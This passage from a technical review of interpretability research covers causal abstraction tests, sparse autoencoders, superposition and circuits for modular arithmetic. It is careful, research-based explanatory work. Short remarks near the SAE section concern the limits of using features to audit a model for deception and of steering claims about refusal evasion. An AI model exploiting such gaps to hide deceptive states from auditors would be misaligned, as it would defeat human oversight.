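Their first task was again to judge whether two pairs are alike, but each item was now a list of four numbers. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 units until it was over 99% accurate. Linear maps aligned the first two layers well with the algorithm that checks each pair separately, but IIA fell substantially in the third, which might indicate that the network has combined the two comparisons by then. Non-linear maps reached nearly perfect IIA in all three layers, so they gave no evidence of where the comparisons are combined. The most complex map also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

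None of the maps worked for one algorithm, which copies the first item into a variable and computes the answer from that and the other three items. IIA stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The non-linear map could fit 1,000 training swaps with over 99% accuracy, but with 1.28 million it did not get above 55% even on the swaps it had trained on, so it was probably too small to memorise them. Geiger and colleagues cite the difficulty of learning such maps as a sign of how contrived they are. Maps to this algorithm were indeed hard to learn, but the other algorithms were easy to align.

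For the second task, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights and sentences in which one person gives something to another. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it outputs the other name. With non-linear maps, IIA was perfect for untrained models of every size. The two smallest models never learned the task, but they could still be aligned with the algorithm, though less accurately after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suspect that late in training these models' activations crowd into a few directions, which makes information harder for the map to extract.

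They followed the largest model through its training. The model began to succeed at the task around step 3,000, but the most complex map had nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Simpler non-linear maps reached perfect IIA only later. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's performance. Repeating part of the experiment with five other versions of the model gave similar results, except that one version never learned the task and the researchers found no good map for another.

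These results go beyond the theorem, which guarantees that a map exists but not that anyone could find it from limited data. Here, ordinary training found maps that worked on new sentences. The theorem also assumes that the network solves the task, but the untrained models don't solve it.

A network that fails a task can still score perfectly on IIA, which Sutter and colleagues calculated only from runs with a swap. If an experimenter applies φ and then reverses it without a swap, the activations are unchanged and the network gives its usual wrong answer. After a swap, however, φ⁻¹ can convert the mixture into activations that produce the right answer, in which case the map has learned the task rather than the network. The full definition of causal abstraction also includes runs without any intervention, and the untrained models' wrong answers on those runs are enough to show that they don't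 implement the algorithm. If a network succeeds at the task, its answers on those runs can't show which algorithm it implements, because every correct algorithm gives the same ones.

### The case for linear maps and its cost

Allowing only linear maps makes the test informative again. This restriction excludes the trick with D₁ and D₂, and with it the test distinguished the trained Pythia model from the untrained one. Another reason to expect linear encoding is that later layers begin by taking weighted sums of activations, so they can read information along a direction immediately. Chalmers was reluctant to reject Putnam's mapping for using "unnatural" states because he saw no objective way to define them, but linearity does have a definition.

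An analyst who allows only linear maps assumes part of what the analysis is meant to find out. If the network stores a variable in some other way, the test will miss it. Unrestricted maps, however, will find any algorithm the analyst looks for. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. An analyst can choose something in between and weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, but nobody has a principled way to decide how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies, just as nobody has settled how large a probe should be.

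How serious this is depends on how often networks encode things non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite findings that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. These are weaker counterexamples than they seem, because a circle, for example, lies in a plane, and a linear map can pick out that plane and swap everything in it at once. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn argued in 2024 that the linear representation hypothesis, properly understood, allows features with several dimensions.

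Small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, are a clearer exception. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained some to repeat sequences of symbols and found that they stored each item's symbol as a direction and its position as a size. When a symbol occurred twice, both occurrences lay along the same line, so no linear map could separate them.

Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a pretrained language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. Othello-GPT had seemed to store the board non-linearly until researchers labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of by colour. These findings are a reason to try linear maps first on language models, although most of the searches used linear methods, which would have missed variables stored non-linearly.

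Requiring the mapping to be linear does not rule out every false match either. The misleading route that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 ran along a single direction. In the Pythia experiments, the IIA of linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues think this suggests that even linear maps can learn some of the task.

### Asking the map to predict

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion and agree that, in their minimal sense of "implement", a network that meets the conditions implements every algorithm for its task. For them, causal explanation means knowing how to control a system and what would happen if things were different. Even a contrived map is faultless by that standard, because an experimenter can use it to work out exactly how to produce each result. They suggest reading the proof as a method for controlling the network.

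They argue, however, that not every implementation in this sense explains much, because a contrived map is little help in predicting what a network will do on new inputs or after further training. If the algorithm's variables correspond to states that the network relies on, a new input should give those states the right values, and the algorithm should predict the network's answer. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues, who located variables with linear maps and used those variables to predict whether a model would succeed on altered versions of a task. One task asks whether a price lies between two numbers, and an altered version might give the price in Turkish lira.

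Sutter and colleagues also emphasise generalisation. In their main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but the names in them were not. When they used entirely different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a working map for the untrained model with 410 million weights. For the trained model, a non-linear map was still perfect and a linear one did reasonably well. So a test on new names separated the trained model from the untrained one without assuming linearity. This is the best evidence that generalisation can replace a limit on the map, but it comes from one task and one size of model, and the search may have missed a working map for the untrained model.

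The choice of held-out inputs also matters. Testing on new sentences with old names did not expose the untrained model. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, recommend that researchers state which interventions they used and which explanations those interventions cannot tell apart. For instance, if changing a state makes a model refuse requests, the result supports a claim about the prompts tested, but not about new attempts to get round the refusal.

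Other methods restrict the mapping through assumptions about how the examples vary, rather than about how the network encodes information. Some of these methods learn from pairs of texts that differ in a few respects, and can provably recover the properties that vary, except for their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together, these methods can't separate them.

Even if a map is required to generalise, the triviality result still holds in principle. The theorem's map works on every possible input, so for any algorithm there is a map that would pass. But the requirement makes false matches rarer, because an analyst who fits a map to a limited sample is unlikely to find a contrived one that also works on all other inputs, unless the network's own structure makes the task easier. How much rarer they become depends on how different the new inputs are from the sample.

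A stricter test would be to fix the map, train the network further, and see whether it still works. The theorem implies that some map will fit the retrained network, but not that the old one will. Neither Sutter and colleagues nor Geiger and colleagues ran this test. An observer still chooses the map, as Searle would presumably point out, but once it is fixed, the observer has no say in whether it correctly predicts the network's answers to sentences with unfamiliar names.

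## Choosing the units that carry meaning

An alignment map can only find variables that an analyst has already thought of. Nobody has a list of these variables for most of what a language model does, so researchers also try to divide its activations into parts before they know what the parts mean. Individual neurons are the obvious choice, and some respond to one recognisable thing, like the English–Italian unit in the family network. But Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observe in *Toy Models of Superposition* that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

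### Three features in two neurons

Elhage and colleagues suggest that networks store more properties of the input, or features, than they have neurons. A network can do this by giving the features overlapping directions, which they call superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a small case with three directions in a plane, at 120° to each other. Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B, and stores "in French" along (1, 0), "about law" along (−0.5, 0.87) and "a recipe" along (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero.

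| Text | A | B | Reading for French | Reading for law | Reading for recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In French | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About law | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A recipe | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| In French and about law | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Although there are three features and only two neurons, the readings are exactly right when a text has only one of the features. But the neurons are hard to interpret. Neuron A goes up for French and down for both law and recipes, so a value of −0.5 could mean either law or recipes. When two features are present, their readings are half the right size, and when all three are present, the readings are the same as when none are. The scheme therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once.

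Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important ones. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger layers can store many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

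A network can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition. If it stores two features along perpendicular directions, both at 45° to the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features even though the features don't overlap. With or without superposition, the meaningful units are directions rather than neurons. Superposition is another reason to distrust a probe's low score. If one number stores two features as their difference, a linear probe can't explain more than half of the variance in either. But if both features are rare, a nonlinear probe that treats positive values as one feature and negative values as the other is almost always right.

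### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to find such directions without labels. They run the language model on a large body of text and record its activations, h, at one layer. The SAE's first step, the encoder, computes a value for every item on a long list:

fᵢ = max(0, uᵢ·h + bᵢ)

where uᵢ is a direction and bᵢ a constant. The second step, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activations by adding up another set of directions in those amounts:

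ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the u's, b's and d's and the constant c to lower the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty that pushes most of the values to zero, and λ sets its weight. Multiplying each value by the length of its direction prevents training from lowering the penalty just by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions. Some designs, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest values.

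In the plane with three directions, an SAE with three items could use the same three directions for both steps. It would then perfectly rebuild the internal state for any text with one feature, using one active value. Researchers also call the items on an SAE's list features, although they still need to test whether these items match the properties that the network itself represents. In the rest of this section, "feature" means an item on an SAE's list.

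Features come without names, so a researcher labels one by reading the inputs that activate it most strongly and describing what they have in common. An SAE can have millions of features, so researchers usually get a language model to write the descriptions. They score a description by how well a language model can use it to predict where the feature is active.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

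In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, though 65% of them were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a given token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

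One feature's strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Another Claude model rated how well that label fitted the text for about 1,000 of the feature's activations, and the strong activations all scored highly. The feature also responded to the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in languages including Greek and Korean, and to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text.

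To test the feature's causal effect, Templeton and colleagues held it at ten times its highest normal value while the model answered a prompt that would not have activated it. The model started to identify itself as the bridge, but at a value far outside the feature's usual range.

The researchers tested another feature by both raising and lowering its activation. It was active on a misspelled variable in three programming languages and on errors such as dividing by zero, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. When they set it to three times its maximum while the model read correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they set it to minus five times its maximum on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. The researchers had labeled the feature based only on the inputs that activated it, yet the label also predicted how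 changing the feature would affect the output.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is irrelevant to the bridge most of the time it is active, so its name creates a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues do report weaker activations on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges, but they point out that the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most. That is a fair defence of using the feature to control the model, but anyone using it to detect mentions of the bridge would have to ignore its weak activations.

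### Labels that change with the dataset

Strong activations can also suggest a label that is wrong. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. Neuron 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs in a dataset from Quora, to sentences about historical events that began with a date in one from Wikipedia, and to sentences about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases in one from novels. A researcher with only one of these datasets would probably have been confident of the label.

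Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron and in only 14% of the sets drawn at random, but also in 82% of the sets that lay furthest along a random direction. Across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to resemble one another. We should therefore expect the top examples to share a theme even when the network doesn't use the direction. Different datasets occupy different regions of the activation space, so the sentences at the far end also differ between datasets. The study looked at neurons and random directions rather than SAE features, but researchers also label SAE features by looking for a theme in their top examples.

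### Features in random networks

Random-network baselines had exposed weak evidence from probes, and they also raised problems for SAEs. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They had a Llama model describe 100 features sampled from each SAE, then use each description to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature.

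In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, though in the smallest the random networks scored lower. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. The random networks had evidently kept words distinguishable, as random versions of BERT did in the experiment on film reviews. The random networks' features were typically active on only one word or a few, so a description such as "the word *because*" could be perfectly accurate. Features covered a wider range of words in later layers, but only in the trained networks. The descriptions were often true, but their scores could not show that training had produced the features.

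Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do find learned structure when researchers know what to look for. Shi and colleagues' survey describes an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues on a transformer trained on chess games. The best SAEs scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board from their features, compared with 0.01 for SAEs trained on a network with random weights. Linear probes scored 0.98, so the SAEs missed some of the board information in the transformer's internal states.

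Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE instead. In some runs they froze the encoder's or decoder's directions at their random starting values. In others they let the decoder's directions move, but only while each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, these restricted SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary ones:

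| Test | Restricted SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Predicting activity from descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a named concept in single features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The unfrozen parts of these SAEs still learned, and a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can have a learned component of 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. But if the tests measured how well an SAE had found the network's own directions, restrictions this severe should have lowered the scores more.

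Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were active much more often than others. Each SAE had exactly 3,200 features. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The directions were independent of each other, which is unlikely to be true of a language model, but the experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well even when most of its features don't match the true directions.

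### Other seeds and other sizes

If an SAE found the network's own units, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched features between the two SAEs to make the matches as similar as possible overall, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other SAE.

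The two SAEs shared 42% of their features when each had 32,768 and was trained on a layer of Pythia 160M, and 30% when each had 131,000 and was trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B. Even among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared features had good descriptions. In a comparison of two SAEs, one had a clear feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other had no match for it. A single run therefore misses features that a researcher would want to find.

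Overlap between runs fell as SAEs got larger and rose with longer training, and SAEs with a penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs. TopK had recovered the most directions in the artificial data, however, so the most consistent design may not be the most accurate. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), cited in Shi and colleagues' survey, found that the features that recur carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. The remaining features tended to lie in subspaces that recurred from run to run. Two runs may therefore find the same plane but different axes within it, in which case labels for individual axes would not carry over.

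An SAE's size also affects which features it finds. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. They moved features from one SAE into another half its size and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Between the SAEs with 1,536 and 768 features, 657 of the larger one's features, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smaller one. Adding features of this kind usually improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller SAE had left information out.

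The larger SAEs had a different problem. Many of their features combined simpler ones. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, while a larger SAE might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

An SAE with enough features can lower its loss by combining colour and shape into one feature, even when the network stores them separately. Suppose the network stores "blue" and "square" along perpendicular directions of length 1. Separate features reconstruct a blue square with two active values of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" feature points along the sum of the two directions, which has length √2, so it gives the same reconstruction for a penalty of about 1.41λ.

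To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE. It described each direction using about four parts from a list of 2,304. The parts for the Albert Einstein feature included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. But the parts explained just 55% of the variance in the directions, and the researchers did not test whether GPT-2 itself combines these parts to represent Einstein.

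A feature can also have gaps where a narrower one takes over. Shi and colleagues' survey describes a case that Chanin and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B. A feature for words beginning with S did not activate on "short", because a feature for that word carried the information about its first letter. When the experimenters removed the "short" feature, the model's preference for the right letter dropped sharply, while removing any other feature had little effect. Reading the examples that most activate the S feature would not reveal this gap.

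### Decomposing the weights

Newer SAE designs fix some of these problems. One kind is trained to rebuild the activations both from its full list of features and from the first part of the list alone, which keeps broad features from breaking up into narrow ones. This reduces gaps like the one at "short", but it imposes a hierarchy that the network may not have. Another kind learns to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. In one comparison, an ordinary SAE used 593 features for a cluster around a direction that had almost no effect on the output after the first token, while a version of the new kind used two. But the simplest version learned different features with each seed.

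Some researchers have stopped decomposing activations and are decomposing the weights instead. A layer's weights form a matrix W that turns one list of numbers into another, and any such matrix is a sum of simple pieces:

Wh = (p₁·h)q₁ + (p₂·h)q₂ + …

*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* describes each piece as having one "read" direction (here p) and one "write" direction (q). Although the weights are the network's own, there is more than one way to divide them into pieces. A matrix that copies two numbers unchanged could consist of one piece for each number, or of one piece for their sum and another for their difference. If the network uses only one of the numbers at a time, the first division needs one piece per input and the second needs both pieces. Researchers therefore look for divisions in which each input needs few pieces.

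*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) was an early method of this kind. In 2026, *Interpreting LM Parameters*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, introduced a successor called VPD. VPD adds a strict causal requirement. On a given input, removing any combination of the pieces it marks as unimportant should not change the model's output. During training, an adversarial search looks for the combinations whose removal would change the output most.

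VPD has been applied to a language model with about 67 million weights. Shi and colleagues' survey reports that between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces stayed in use whether the method started with half the standard number of pieces, 38,912, or with four times as many. In a similar test of transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate a feed-forward step, the number of features in use rose with the size of the list. VPD's stable count is the best sign so far that a method's units depend more on the network than on the size of the list, although it doesn't guarantee that every run finds the same pieces. VPD can also find pieces that span several attention heads.

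VPD only partly meets the causal requirement. After 320 steps, an adversarial search could still find removals of supposedly unimportant pieces that changed the output drastically. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about, but this is a prediction that has not yet been tested on such a model.

### Several maps of one network

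Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not as a list of what the model uses. Leask and colleagues similarly advise researchers to try several sizes and choose one that suits the task. A road map and a geological map divide the same land differently, and neither is wrong. On this view, it doesn't matter that another seed would have produced different features, as long as these are useful for the task.

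Causal tests support this defence because their results don't depend on how a direction was found. If lowering the code-error feature makes the model ignore bugs, it does so whether or not another SAE would have found that feature. The defence covers any claim about a particular direction that researchers have tested, such as "this detects faulty code on inputs like these" or "raising this makes the model predict an error message".

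Such tests need baselines too. On the editing test in the table, restricted SAEs did as well as ordinary ones, so a good score on it is not evidence that training found better directions. In later work on the sentences about Mary and John, Makelov and colleagues used a harder test, in which they tried to control GPT-2's answer by changing only a few features. On that test, an SAE with a frozen random decoder did much worse than trained ones.

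In tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, cited in Shi and colleagues' survey, probes that used SAE features did worse on average than ordinary linear probes, even when data was scarce or labels were noisy. Researchers who can already name a property are usually better off training an ordinary linear probe for it, but an SAE can suggest properties nobody had thought to look for.

Anyone who makes this defence gives up the claim that an SAE's features are the network's own units, and still can't show that they form a complete list. Elhage and colleagues hoped that researchers could one day list every feature in a model, and Olah suggested in 2023 that such a list might let them show that a model will never lie. A partial list, however useful, isn't enough for that. An auditor who finds no feature for deception in one SAE can't conclude that the model has no such state, because a larger SAE, or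 one trained from a different seed, might have found one.

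## Small networks whose mechanisms have been worked out

Researchers have come closest to explaining every internal state in small networks that do a single arithmetic operation. These networks have so few possible inputs that researchers can test an explanation on all of them. The mathematics of the operation is also well understood, so researchers can use it to guess what the states might stand for.

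### Adding numbers as angles

Addition modulo 7 gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 7, so 3 + 5 is 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered its training pairs correctly, but it failed on the others until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. It then began to get nearly all of them right, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

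According to Nanda and colleagues, the network treats numbers as angles. It places each number n on a circle at the angle wn, where w = 2πk/P. P is the modulus, and k, the frequency, is how many times the numbers go round the circle before they repeat. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, then adds the two angles with identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
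sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For a given c, this is a weighted sum of the two values from the previous step, so one layer of weights can compute it. A cosine is greatest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens when c is the right answer.

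Take 3 + 5 modulo 7 with k = 1. Neighbouring numbers are 360°/7, or about 51.4°, apart, so 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. The cosine and sine are −0.901 and 0.434 for 3, and −0.223 and −0.975 for 5. The identities give

cosine of the sum = (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) ≈ 0.62
sine of the sum = (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) ≈ 0.78

These are the cosine and sine of 51.4°, the angle of 1 on the circle. The table gives the score for each possible answer, first with this frequency alone and then with k = 2 added.

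| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Score with k = 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores highest, but only by 0.38 over the next-highest answers. Adding the second frequency raises this margin to 1.60, because both waves are high only at the right answer. Modulo 113, a single frequency would give a margin of about 0.0015, so a network needs several.

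### The evidence for the angles

Nanda and colleagues offered four kinds of evidence that the network works this way:

| What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|
| The lists of numbers that represent the inputs | Only 6 of 56 possible frequencies were present in any strength, and later steps used 5 of them |
| The weights from the hidden units to the outputs | Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, accounted for nearly everything; the activations along them fitted the formulas for a + b, with 93% to 98% of the variance explained |
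| Single hidden units | For 433 of 512 units, a formula with one frequency explained over 85% of the variance |
| The effect of removing frequencies from the outputs | Removing any of the five did serious damage; removing everything else cut the loss by 70% |

The last row matters most, because a network can contain a regular pattern that it doesn't use. When the researchers removed the ten directions from the hidden activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers the same probability. When they kept only those directions, the loss fell to half its original value. The rest of the activity was apparently noise or a remnant of memorised answers.

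The explanation also made it possible to tell when the mechanism formed, which the network's accuracy didn't show. Nanda and colleagues tested earlier versions of the network with only the five frequencies, and then without them. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the network came to depend on these frequencies for its training pairs, while its ordinary loss hardly changed on those pairs or on new ones. The mechanism had therefore formed well before the jump in accuracy, which came as training removed the memorised answers.

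Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, point out that this evidence checks the steps of the explanation one at a time, but small errors could build up when the steps run in sequence. Three steps that are each wrong on 2% of inputs could together be wrong on 6%. They therefore also require a test in which an experimenter computes the first few steps using only the explanation, converts the result back into activations, and has the network run the remaining steps.

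They applied their standard to a two-layer transformer that judged whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five true-or-false variables could be true. The first layer collected the two terms of each clause, and the second evaluated the formula under different settings of the variables. A known method solves such formulas quickly even with many variables, but the network could work without it because five variables have only 32 possible settings.

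### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) later questioned how the network gets from two angles to their sum. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, they call the method described above the "clock". It has to multiply values from different inputs, such as cos(wa) and cos(wb), which attention can do. They trained one transformer with ordinary attention and another with constant attention, which can only add the inputs together. Both learned to add modulo 59 perfectly, but the second used a different method, which they named the "pizza".

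The pizza method averages the two points instead of adding their angles. For 3 and 5 modulo 7, the midpoint lies in the direction of 4, about 62% of the way from the centre to the edge. The midpoints for 4 + 4, 2 + 6 and every other pair with the same answer lie on the same line through the centre. The network therefore has to work out which line the midpoint is nearest to, much like finding which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on. It can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and ordinary hidden units can compute absolute values. The score for each answer comes out as

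|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first makes all the scores smaller when the two inputs are far apart on the circle:

| Pair (the answer is 1 modulo 7) | Clock's score for 1 | Pizza's score for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.22 |

The pizza method fails when the two inputs are exactly opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the sums differ. Networks get round this by using several circles with different frequencies. The constant-attention network got 32.8% of pairs right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

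The clock and pizza methods both give the right answers, so Zhong and colleagues had to tell them apart by how the size of the scores varied. When they isolated each circle in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. They also measured, from 0 to 1, how independent the right answer's score was of the distance between the inputs. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. Across many networks, the results shifted from pizza to clock as they gradually increased attention.

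Most of Zhong and colleagues' networks fitted neither description. By their standard, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and no more than 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some networks arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers left these networks for later work.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are not really competing accounts of how networks do modular addition. They compare what networks do to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets someone identify a whole number from 0 to 90 from its remainders after dividing by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each remainder leaves a set of candidates, and only one number is in both sets.

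McCracken and colleagues think networks do this approximately. The hidden units for one frequency respond to a band of neighbouring candidates on that frequency's circle, and only the right answer scores highly on every circle. Their theory implies that the number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus. They found this pattern in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks, which they consider different implementations of one abstract algorithm.

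That claim concerns a higher level of description, so it could be true even if the clock and the pizza used different steps. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) claim more specifically that the steps are the same. They downloaded a "clock" and a "pizza" that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the totals entering the hidden units, before the non-linear step. In both networks, two numbers explained over 99% of the variance across all the units of one frequency. Plotted against each other, these numbers filled a disc, as midpoints do, whereas sums of angles would have lain on the edge of a circle. The researchers conclude that the clock could exist but doesn't arise naturally in such networks.

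This is strong evidence that the clock method does not explain those totals, because it comes from the network that was thought to use that method. The two networks still differ in how much their scores depend on the distance between the inputs. Only the middle step of the 2023 explanation has changed. The inputs are still on circles, and the outputs still peak where c equals a + b. The earlier ablations could not have exposed the mistake, because both methods use the same frequencies and produce the same kind of output.

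Modular multiplication seemed much harder to interpret than addition because networks appeared to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of frequencies. Multiplication can be turned into addition by writing each number as a power of the same base and adding the exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 starting with 3⁰ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent for a transformer that multiplied modulo 113, its internal states used only a few frequencies, and its hidden units fell into clear groups. As with "black" and "white" in Othello, the states had looked complicated because researchers were describing them in the wrong terms.

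### The dispute over permutations

A permutation rearranges a list, and applying two in a row gives another permutation. A list of five items has 120 permutations. Unlike in addition, the order can change the result, so a network that learns to combine two permutations has to keep track of which comes first.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks combine permutations using matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. They call such an assignment a representation, and call it irreducible if it doesn't break down into smaller ones. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them to get the matrix for ab. To score each answer c, it multiplies that matrix by the one for the permutation that undoes c, then adds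 up the diagonal of the result. The total is greatest when c is ab. Rotation matrices do the same for modular addition, so the clock would be a special case.

Their evidence was similar to the evidence for addition. In their main network, two irreducible representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores for all 120 answers. Keeping only that part of the scores reduced the loss by 70%.

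In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that each hidden unit received only a few distinct values from each permutation. These values corresponded to cosets, which are equal-sized sets of permutations that share a property, such as sending item 1 to the same place.

One kind of unit helps to detect whether the combined permutation sends item 1 to place 5. This happens when the first permutation sends item 1 to the place whose contents the second sends to place 5. The first permutation contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the unit, depending on where it sends item 1. The second contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on which of the same five places it sends to place 5. The contributions cancel only if the two places match. The unit turns on only when the total is positive, so detecting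 negative totals takes another unit with the signs reversed. When both units are off, item 1 goes to place 5.

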